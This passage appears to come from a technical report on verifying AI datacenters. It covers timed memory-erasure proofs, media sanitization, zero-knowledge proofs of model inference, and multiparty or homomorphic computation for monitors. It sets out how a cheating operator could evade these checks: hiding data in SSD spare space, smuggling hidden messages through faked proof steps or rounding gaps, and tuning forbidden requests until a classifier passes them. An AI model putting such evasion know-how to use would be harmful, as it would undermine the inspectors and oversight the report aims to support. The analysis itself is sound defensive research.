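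A dishonest device might throw labels away and recalculate them when asked. This would be easy for a label near the start of the graph, which might take only one hash. Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed a graph with many interlocking paths, and the device stores only labels that are slow to rebuild. If the device has room for all but ten of these labels, at least ten of the possible questions require a chain of at least γ hashes, whichever labels it keeps. Each hash in the chain needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't make the chain faster to compute.

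Let q be the number of hashes a cheat can calculate in one round trip, the time between sending a question and receiving the answer. The test works if

q < γ

because a cheat then can't finish the chain before the deadline. As with the random checks in the sealed room, each further question makes cheating harder to hide.

In one example, the checker wants to find any hidden program of at least 6 kilobytes on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory. A device hiding 6 kilobytes has a 94% chance of passing each question, so asking 112 questions reduces its chance of passing them all to about one in 1,000.

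This figure assumes that the cheat never guesses, although it may compress or rearrange the labels in any way it likes. Bursuc and colleagues also prove a weaker limit for attackers who do guess. It treats each label of w bits as if it held only

w − log₂ m − log₂ q

bits, where m is the number of stored labels in the graph. The reduction leaves some memory that the proof doesn't cover.

The device can also build the graph almost entirely in the space that the finished labels will occupy. Otherwise it would need a large working area, which could hide old data. The erasing program still needs some space, because it can't overwrite itself while running.

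### Amodo Design's experiments

Amodo Design adapted this scheme for AI servers in 2026 to let an inspector check an operator. An operator with a secret training run has to store the half-trained model between steps. If the inspector can make the operator wipe its servers and reload only approved files, the secret run loses its progress.

The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, with an attached solid-state drive (SSD). They cut the operating system to the minimum, leaving out even the display software, and loaded it over the network. They built the erasing program into the kernel because an ordinary program can't control all of a computer's memory. The machine crashed when they misjudged which parts of memory were safe to overwrite. The working version wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the Pi's 2 gigabytes of memory and all of the drive that the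 computer could access.

They then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor. They chose the BLAKE3 hash function for the GPUs and an AES-based one for the main processor. Each is faster on its own kind of chip, which makes it harder to cheat by using the GPUs to rebuild the main processor's labels, or the reverse.

Their worked example has 130 GiB of memory, or about 140 gigabytes. At 32 bytes each, about 4.4 billion labels fill it. To produce them, the machine has to calculate 2,084 times as many, since most labels in the graph are temporary or too easy to rebuild. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, the time is

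(9.1 × 10^12) ÷ (40.9 × 10^6 per second) ≈ 61 hours

This figure corrects Amodo Design's first results, which left out part of the requirement that only slow-to-rebuild labels may count.

The engineers shortened the wipe by splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph. They assumed a round trip of one millisecond, in which a cheating device could calculate q = 40,900 hashes. The graph's design requires γ to be a power of two, so they chose 65,536, the first one above q. Each chunk needs 65,536 stored labels, or two mebibytes. The extra work per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so these smaller graphs reduce it about fourfold. The processor can also fill many chunks at once, and the tests used 32 threads.

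Amodo Design scaled the results up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system and estimated a wipe time of 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes, not counting the disks. In a test on a one-terabyte SSD with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, the speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, but Amodo Design has not yet tested this.

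The 43-minute estimate is encouraging, but its security margin is thin. With γ at 65,536 and q at 40,900, a cheat who could hash about 60% faster than Amodo Design's test machine could rebuild a missing label within a millisecond. A shorter deadline would widen the margin, and should be possible because reading from memory takes about 100 billionths of a second and fast network equipment adds a few millionths.

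The limit for attackers who guess is a harder problem. With 256-bit labels and these values of m and q, the formula gives about 225 bits per label, so the proof covers at most 88% of the memory. The proof doesn't rule out hiding data in the other 12%, though this doesn't mean anyone knows how to do it.

### What the checker has to know about the hardware

The checker needs to know the device's total memory. A device that has 140 gigabytes but reports 130 can answer every question correctly and still keep 10 gigabytes of old data. Software can't confirm the total, because operating systems give programs virtual memory addresses and move data between memory chips and disks in the background.

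The device also has to fill all its memory before the questions begin, and keep it full until they end. If it wiped one disk at a time, it could move the old data to a disk it had already wiped. Connected machines could move old data between them in the same way, so Amodo Design wants to wipe a whole system at once.

No other machine may supply the answers either. According to Cankaya, reading from a server's own memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds (millionths). A deadline of one millisecond is hundreds of times too long to tell these apart. Equipment next to the server might be able to time answers precisely enough, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has distinguished one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network. Unplugging the network cables is a simpler way to rule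 out other machines.

Published figures for the memory that a wipe misses range from megabytes to more than 100 terabytes, mainly because they describe different things:

| Memory left unwiped | What it refers to | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 100 megabytes | Main memory of the Raspberry Pi | Test result |
| Less than 1 GiB in total | What should remain once the operating system is small enough | Amodo Design's target |
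| About 110 terabytes | Spare space on the SSDs in a whole GB200 rack | A critic's estimate from Amodo Design's figures |

SSDs contain more storage than they show to the computer because they need spare cells to replace those that wear out. The critic of *AI 2040: Plan A* assumed that a cheating operator would reprogram the drives' controllers to store data in this spare space. For comparison, Amodo Design estimates that a rack has 500 terabytes of memory to fill. The 1 GiB target is therefore realistic only if the SSDs have no usable spare space, or if the operator keeps them outside the machines that need wiping. A contributor to the plan favours moving them out, which would also reduce the time to about 43 minutes.

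The wipe also misses other places. Drivers and the erasing program have to stay in memory while it runs. Disk controllers have their own built-in software, which filling the disk doesn't replace. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design lists wiping them as an open question.

### Turning the test on the monitor

To check a monitor for retained data, the two sides would have to swap roles, with the operator asking the questions and the inspector's device answering them. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Amodo Design's results show that the method can work on AI hardware, but a retained prompt is much smaller than a hidden training run.

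Suppose the monitor, with 130 GiB of memory, keeps the 30-kilobyte lab report. It has to leave out only about 940 of its 4.4 billion labels. For a 95% chance of hitting a missing label, the operator would have to ask roughly 14 million questions, which would take nearly four hours at a millisecond each. For the same chance of finding a hidden area that takes up 1% of the memory, the operator would need only about 300 questions, which would take less than a third of a second.

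Unwiped memory is also a bigger problem when the concern is retained data rather than secret training. A secret training run needs many terabytes, so 1 GiB of unwiped memory is of little use to it, but that 1 GiB could hold about 35,000 copies of the lab report.

Perito and Tsudik's scheme from 2010 may be better suited to a monitor. Its single answer depends on every bit the operator sends, so a monitor that had dropped any bits would have to guess them. The sealed room already provides the isolation the scheme needs. Sending 130 GiB takes about three seconds on a link of 400 gigabits a second, if the monitor can store data that fast. But Perito and Tsudik's security argument is informal, and Gil-Pons and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what properties the hash function must have.

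The hardest part would be establishing how much memory the monitor has, because the inspector may have built the monitor. The Russian engineers who studied CIVET worried about memory chips disguised as other components. A monitor could pass any of these tests without overwriting such a chip. The operator would therefore have to examine the circuit boards, which would be at least as important as the timed questions.

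A wipe also removes the inspector's software and any evidence about a disputed verdict. The two sides would have to settle disputes before the wipe, or agree on what to save and who keeps it.

### Ordinary ways to erase a device

Organisations erase old equipment every day without any timed test. The main US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the government's standards agency, NIST. The current version, Revision 2, replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. The guidance is meant for organisations that want their own data gone before they sell, reuse or throw away a device. An inspector who wants to keep a copy has the opposite motive, so the operator has to ask what evidence each method would leave.

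The July 2025 draft of the guidelines (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) calls the mildest level of erasure "clear", which usually means writing new data over everything the user can reach. The draft advises against overwriting a disk many times, an old practice that adds very little protection. It also warns that overwriting can miss the spare areas of an SSD. In its example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage but shows only 900 to the user. The hidden 124 gigabytes could hold about four million copies of the lab report. An operator who read the visible part afterwards and found only the new data still wouldn't know whether the hidden part held old data.

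Many drives have a built-in erase command that is supposed to cover the hidden areas too. It can reach the draft's next level, "purge", at which even a well-equipped laboratory can't recover the data but the device may remain usable. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that the user then has to trust the manufacturer to have built the command properly. In a 2011 study reported by Tom's Hardware, researchers tried the command on 12 SSDs and found four completely empty. Another drive reported that it was clean, but the researchers could still read all its data. Drives have changed a great deal since 2011, but a success message is still only the drive's own report. According to NIST, the final guidelines give more attention to establishing trust in the manufacturer's version of these methods. For technical details they refer readers to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883.

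**Destroying the key.** If a drive encrypts everything it stores, erasing the key makes all the data unreadable at once. This also works for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical disks. Apple's servers do this by replacing their disk keys at every restart. But it gives a distrustful operator little evidence, because the inspector may have another copy of the key even if the operator sees the monitor erase its own. The encrypted data also remains on the disk, and it may not stay unreadable forever.

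**Cutting the power.** Ordinary working memory, including CIVET's, loses its contents without electricity, so unplugging a monitor that has no permanent storage could erase everything it holds. The contributor to *Plan A* suggested that cutting the power to a rack might be faster than filling its memory with labels. The operator can watch someone pull the plug, but still has to rule out a hidden battery or permanent memory chip and wait long enough for the contents to fade.

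**Physical destruction** gives a distrustful operator the clearest evidence, because both sides can watch it and neither has to trust the device's software or manufacturer. It also destroys hidden memory chips if every part of the device goes into the furnace. The draft lists disintegrating, burning, melting, crushing and shredding. It advises against crushing and shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern storage is so dense that fragments may still be readable. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may also leave parts that a laboratory could read.

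The operator would have to guard the device from the moment it first received a prompt until it was destroyed, so that nobody could remove a chip or swap the device for a copy. Cost also limits this approach. The parties to a treaty could afford to melt a network tap built around a $4,000 chip, at least at the end of its working life. The sealed room's AI chips are far more expensive, so the two sides could leave them in the room and destroy them only when they break down or the agreement ends.

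## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation

Two cryptographic methods let an inspector check a computation without receiving readable data, which leaves the inspector no storage to wipe or destroy afterwards. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator runs the computation on its own machines and sends the inspector evidence that the result is correct. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly run the computation on data that none of them can read alone. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) need much less computation than either method, but the operator must trust the company that made the chip.

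### Statement, witness and commitment

A zero-knowledge proof has a public part, the statement, and a private part, the witness. The statement might be that the model with a given published hash produced a given answer to a given prompt. The witness is the hidden data that makes the statement true, here the model's weights. The published hash is a commitment, which stops the operator from using different weights for different proofs. Anyone who checks the proof learns that the operator has weights that make the statement true, but nothing else about them.

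Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves answers from open language models. In simplified form, the operator has to show that

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, y is the answer and F is the exact sequence of calculations. Chatbots choose partly at random among likely words, so r is a random number that settles those choices, and the operator can't pick it. The statement also includes a rule for when the answer ends. Without that rule, the operator could cut an answer short and still prove it.

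Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

and the semicolons separate rows. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the inspector picks a random column of numbers v, say (1, 2), and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. Both come to (63, 143). If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, C × v would be (63, 145), and the mismatch would expose the error. A wrong C can survive an unlucky choice of v, but if the inspector picks each number from two billion possibilities, the chance is at most one in two billion. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test needs 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

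This simple test requires the inspector to see the matrices. A proof system applies related tests to data that stays with the operator. In outline, Sable works like this:

1. Before serving anyone, the operator encodes the weights with some redundancy, hashes them and publishes the commitment.
2. After answering a prompt, the operator goes through the calculation again and commits to the intermediate results. A 16,384-token text produces about 600 billion numbers in a model with 32 billion parameters, so Sable handles one layer of the model at a time.
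3. The operator hashes everything it has committed to and uses the hash to choose the random test points. It can't predict the hash, so it can't prepare false results that pass only at those points.
4. The tests run backward from the answer to the prompt. Each one reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before.
5. The operator opens small, randomly chosen parts of the committed data to show that the tests used the right numbers.
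6. The inspector checks all this against the published commitment, without needing the weights.

A zero-knowledge system adds random numbers to the process, so that the test results and the opened parts reveal nothing about the witness.

### What still shows

Sable's statement contains the full prompt and answer. This suits customers who want to know which model answered them, because they have already read both. But an inspector who checked the same proof would need to see the drug company's lab report. To prevent that, the operator would have to move the prompt and answer into the witness and leave only their hashes, such as those from a network tap, in the statement. The critic of *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an arrangement, in which taps record the traffic and the operator proves that each input led to the matching output.

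*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system that hides the provider's instructions to the model and the model's private reasoning, but leaves the customer's request and the visible reply in the statement being proved, which the verifier can see. An operator considering a monitoring scheme that uses zero-knowledge proofs should therefore ask which data the proofs hide.

Some proofs hide nothing at all. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and each proof opens 153 randomly chosen places, out of about 4.2 million, in every column of encoded weights. After T proofs, the inspector has seen about

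1 − e^(−153T ÷ 4,194,304)

of the places. Because of the redundancy, half of them are enough to calculate the rest, and the inspector reaches half after about 19,000 proofs. At the 3,000 checks a day in Cankaya's example, that would take less than a week. Solberg accordingly recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. Adding secrecy need not cost much. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, gives a figure of about 3% extra work for VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of this general type.

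The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up secrecy for speed. On a model with seven billion parameters, committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove it. But each proof from the faster method is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights and intermediate results, which the inspector could keep.

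Even a true zero-knowledge proof usually reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number and shape of its layers. The critic of *Plan A* ran small experiments that hid the weights but not the architecture, and thought this was standard practice. FlashProve-Next is meant to hide the architecture as well, but Song has put off hiding the differences between kinds of architecture. A proof's size can also reveal the model's size. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this with proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a layer, whatever the layer's dimensions.

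Song points out that if a system sometimes fails to prove an honest answer, and the failures depend on hidden data, the inspector learns something about that data from each failure. A missing verdict from the sealed room can leak information in the same way.

### How fast the costs fell

In 2024, the best-known early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The developers' project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, rounds this to 15 minutes. *DiFR* (2025) reports that committing to the weights took another 986 seconds.

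*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days. That estimate multiplies the 803 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed its own proof. Solberg shows that the operator can instead prove every token at once, by running the finished answer through the model in a single pass and proving that pass. Other methods were slower than zkLLM. For example, a general-purpose tool from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with seven billion parameters.

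In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one Nvidia H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second, and that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The operator first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one previous system had proved this model's output, taking 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number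 of tokens.

The startup Attestable announced similar speeds in August, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that outsiders couldn't rerun its tests and that the company hadn't named its proof system.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | Yes, according to the company |
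| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 | 110 | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | No |

Proving a response still takes far more computation than generating it. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's baseline was widely used commercial-grade software and Solberg's was Sable's own program for running the model. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving all 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example datacenter would cost about $1.1 billion a day, but proving 3,000 of them would cost $192.

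*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that text length affected proving time much more than weight precision did, although going from 4 to 32 tokens on small models less than doubled the time. Proving time grows more steeply on long texts, because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its test covered only 512 tokens, whereas a training run uses trillions. FAR.AI's account of a research meeting in May, *AViD Workshop 2026*, mentions two groups working on proofs of how much computing a training run used.

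### Proving one token in a billion

The critic of *Plan A* argued that high costs might not matter, because an inspector can demand proofs for a random sample, as with replay in the sealed room. In the critic's own tests on very small models, proving a token took over a million times as long as producing it. If a datacenter sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can then prove

0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one token in a billion.

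An operator could expect to fake about a billion tokens before the inspector sampled one of the fakes. At a few bytes each, these could carry a few gigabytes of hidden messages, which the critic considered tolerable.

A contributor to the plan corrected this after asking specialists. To prove one token, the operator also has to prove the model's work on every token before it. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, each proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so the same 0.1% covers only one token in ten trillion.

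The critic replied that the proof needn't cover the earlier work. A model saves its intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them, so the operator could publish hashes of those results and prove only the single step from them to the next token. But the critic then noticed that a faked step could hide a message in the saved results, which take up around 30 kilobytes per token instead of a few bytes. This increases the room for hidden messages by the same four orders of magnitude that the change reduces the proof, and the billion faked steps could carry tens of terabytes.

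Much of this dispute is now out of date, because a millionfold overhead is no longer realistic. At FlashProve's overhead of 94 times, which already includes the work on earlier tokens, 0.1% of the computing would prove about one request in 94,000. Cankaya's design would check 3,000 requests a day. If each is 1,024 tokens long, proving them would take a single H100 less than eight hours, and checking the proofs would take one 24-thread computer about 14 hours.

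The computation required is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss zero-knowledge proofs for model weights. However, these figures don't include the extra work of hiding prompts behind hashes, and many real requests are much longer than 1,024 tokens. The operator would also have to keep every prompt until the inspector had chosen the sample, as with hash-only taps.

### Proofs that pass when they shouldn't

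A proof system translates a program into a set of equations, called a circuit, that the hidden numbers must satisfy. If the circuit leaves out an equation, the operator can prove a false statement.

Suppose a step divides 57 by 10 and rounds down, so the right result is 5. The circuit checks that

57 = 10 × q + remainder

but its designer forgot to require that the remainder be less than 10. A cheating operator can then claim that q is 3 and the remainder 27. The equation holds, the proof is valid, and the result is wrong. This is the typical flaw in such circuits. In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, the family of short proofs to which FlashProve belongs, and missing equations were the most common problem in the circuits.

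Sable speeds up arithmetic by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number of about 2.1 billion, but this can also let false results pass. With 17 as the prime, the numbers 20 and 3 would count as the same, so a circuit could accept 4 × 5 = 3. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on the size of every intermediate result. The number of table lookups in a long text is also greater than the prime, so enough copies of the same false entry would cancel out and go unnoticed if all the lookups were checked together. Sable therefore checks them in smaller batches.

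These flaws hurt the inspector, who would accept a false claim. The secrecy of the operator's data depends on a different property, which is whether the proof hides the witness. A FlashProve proof is large enough to hold about 600 copies of the lab report, so its size would not protect the data if the proof failed to hide the witness. The inspector can also keep the proof for decades and study it with better methods.

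The FlashProve team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol both rejects false claims and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and that the program that produces the proofs hasn't been verified this way. That program handles the secret data and adds the random numbers that hide it, so it's the part an operator most needs to examine. However, the operator runs it on its own machines and can choose who writes it, which isn't true of the inspector's computer in the sealed room.

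Rounding differences between chips cause problems here, as they do in replay. FlashProve and Sable avoid them by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the ordinary model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagrees with its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so customers might not mind getting answers from them. But an operator who keeps serving the ordinary model often won't be able to prove its answers, even when they are honest.

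The inspector could tolerate some mismatches, but a cheating operator could use that tolerance to send messages. In the critic's tests, an operator could hide about 0.3 bits per token in the gap between the two versions.

Song's system instead checks the ordinary model's calculations to within a rounding margin. To save work, it proves only a random sample of the steps. At the default setting, it guarantees to catch an operator only if at least half of the computing is wrong, with steps weighted by the work they require. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. The largest model for which Song reports a complete timing has only 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

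### Proving that a prompt is harmless

An operator can prove that an agreed classifier with committed weights was run on a hidden prompt and returned "no weapons research". It can't prove directly that the prompt is harmless, because misuse has no mathematical definition. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem by proving what score a secret model achieved on a set of tests, so that customers don't have to trust the developer's claim.

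The proof doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a disguised request for a nerve agent, the proof will still be valid. If it flags the lab report by mistake, the inspector can't read the report to find out, and the drug company may have to choose between showing it and remaining under suspicion.

The operator also needs the classifier's weights to produce the proof. A dishonest operator could use them to practise disguising forbidden requests until they pass. Zero-knowledge proofs can't solve this, because whoever produces the proof has to hold all the hidden data.

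The proof also covers only the calculation it describes. As Song puts it, the claim is about having a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what." Like an attestation report, the proof doesn't show what other chips are doing.

### Splitting a number into shares

Secure multiparty computation can hide the classifier from the operator and the prompt from the inspector at the same time. It usually starts by splitting each number into random-looking pieces called shares.

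Suppose an operator splits the secret 7 among three parties, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. The operator picks two random shares, 62 and 91, and calculates the third, 54, so that the total is 207, which becomes 07. Someone who has only the 62, or both the 62 and the 91, knows nothing about the secret, because the missing shares could be anything and each of the 100 possible secrets is equally likely. Someone who has all three shares can add them to get the secret.

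The parties can add secrets without revealing them. For example, working modulo 100, three parties can split 7 into shares of 62, 91 and 54, and 5 into shares of 20, 48 and 37. Each party adds its two shares, which gives 82, 39 and 91. These total 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplication takes more work, because the parties have to exchange messages. A common method uses three helper numbers prepared in advance: random numbers a and b, and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three but don't know their values. To multiply x by y, they jointly reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. They can then calculate shares of

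x × y = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

With x = 7, y = 5, a = 30 and b = 62, c is 60, d is 77 and e is 43. The four terms end in 60, 74, 90 and 11. These add up to 235, which ends in 35, the product of 7 and 5.

A language model's computation consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle the parties can run a whole classifier this way. The operator contributes shares of the prompt, and the inspector contributes shares of the classifier's weights. At the end, they combine only the shares of the verdict.

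### What a party can do with its share

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest party. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages, for example to change the verdict or trick the others into revealing something. Protecting against malicious parties takes more computation and communication. One method attaches to each share a check value calculated with a key that no party knows, so that an altered share fails the check.

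Even with this protection, the operator could enter a harmless text instead of the prompt the customer sent. To prevent that, the parties would have to check the entered text within the joint computation against a hash from the network tap.

A party that keeps its share of the lab report has only random numbers, which no future computer can turn into text. This is safer than holding an encrypted file, because there is no key to steal and no encryption to break. But if enough parties combine their shares, they can rebuild the whole report. Some protocols require every party to take part, while others need any two of three, which makes the computation faster and lets it continue if one party drops out.

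The number of shares needed to rebuild the data determines whom the operator has to trust not to retain it. Suppose the operator, the inspector and a neutral institute each hold one share. If any two shares are enough, the operator has to trust that the inspector and the institute won't secretly combine theirs, even 20 years later. They would do this on machines the operator can't see, so it would be as hard to detect as ordinary copying. If all three shares are needed, the operator is safe as long as it never reveals its own. It can then destroy that share, which makes the other shares permanently useless, so it doesn't need to verify that anyone else deleted theirs.

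Secure multiparty computation is one of the few arrangements that let the inspected party perform the decisive deletion on its own equipment. That party must still trust that the protocol's code has no flaws, and it must review what the joint computation outputs.

Secure multiparty computation is slow, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the overhead to communication between the parties. In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported that their system, PUMA, took around five minutes to produce one token with the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Later systems built for GPUs are faster. PUMA also assumes honest-but-curious parties, and any two of its three servers could rebuild the data.

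A monitor would have an easier task than a chatbot, because a classifier can read a whole prompt in one pass and return a single answer. But faster chips don't reduce the network delay between the parties. If a computation needs 1,000 rounds of messages and each round takes a tenth of a second to travel between two continents, the parties wait 100 seconds for messages alone.

### Computing on encrypted data

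Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that another has encrypted. Suppose the operator hides 7 and 5 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 21, and sends the inspector 47 and 26. The inspector adds them without learning 7 or 5, and returns 73. The operator subtracts 61, the sum of its secret numbers, and gets 12.

Practical schemes also support multiplication, so they can run a neural network. They add a little random noise to each encrypted number for security, and the noise grows with every step. Before the noise corrupts the data, the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers, which is slow. In 2024 Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a language model with only 110 million parameters, on 128 tokens. A monitor could use a model of that size to sort texts into categories, but at that speed one GPU could check only about 144 short texts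 a day.

Homomorphic encryption suits cloud customers better than inspectors. A customer encrypts a question, the cloud company computes on it in encrypted form, and the customer decrypts the answer. In monitoring, the operator would hold the key, so it would see the result before the inspector did and might lie about it if guilty. To prevent this, the operator and the inspector could split the key between them, or the operator could prove that it had decrypted the result correctly.

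The inspector would also hold an encrypted copy of every prompt it checked, which would break Cankaya's rule that encrypted data must not leave the building. The operator could comply by keeping the inspector's computer on site, but that would again require guards and a sealed room.

### What the result gives away

All these methods protect the data except for what the agreed result reveals. As with a classifier in a TEE, the inspector learns something about the drug company even from a bare flag. A secret classifier makes this risk worse, because the operator can't read it to see what it detects.

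Totals can also expose individuals. Suppose the inspector asks how many of a day's prompts mentioned a certain disease and gets 41, then repeats the question without one customer's prompts and gets 40. The inspector now knows that this customer mentioned the disease. The two sides therefore need to limit which questions the inspector may ask and how often, or add random noise to the answers, as differential privacy does.

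Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these methods for monitoring a working datacenter, though zero-knowledge proofs are the closest to one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that they could help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development, and Constantin mentions regulators who want to confirm that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A proof for that purpose can keep the weights secret, and the regulator could send its own test prompts, so no customer data would have to leave the operator. FlashProve wasn't built to check what real customers typed, which is harder.
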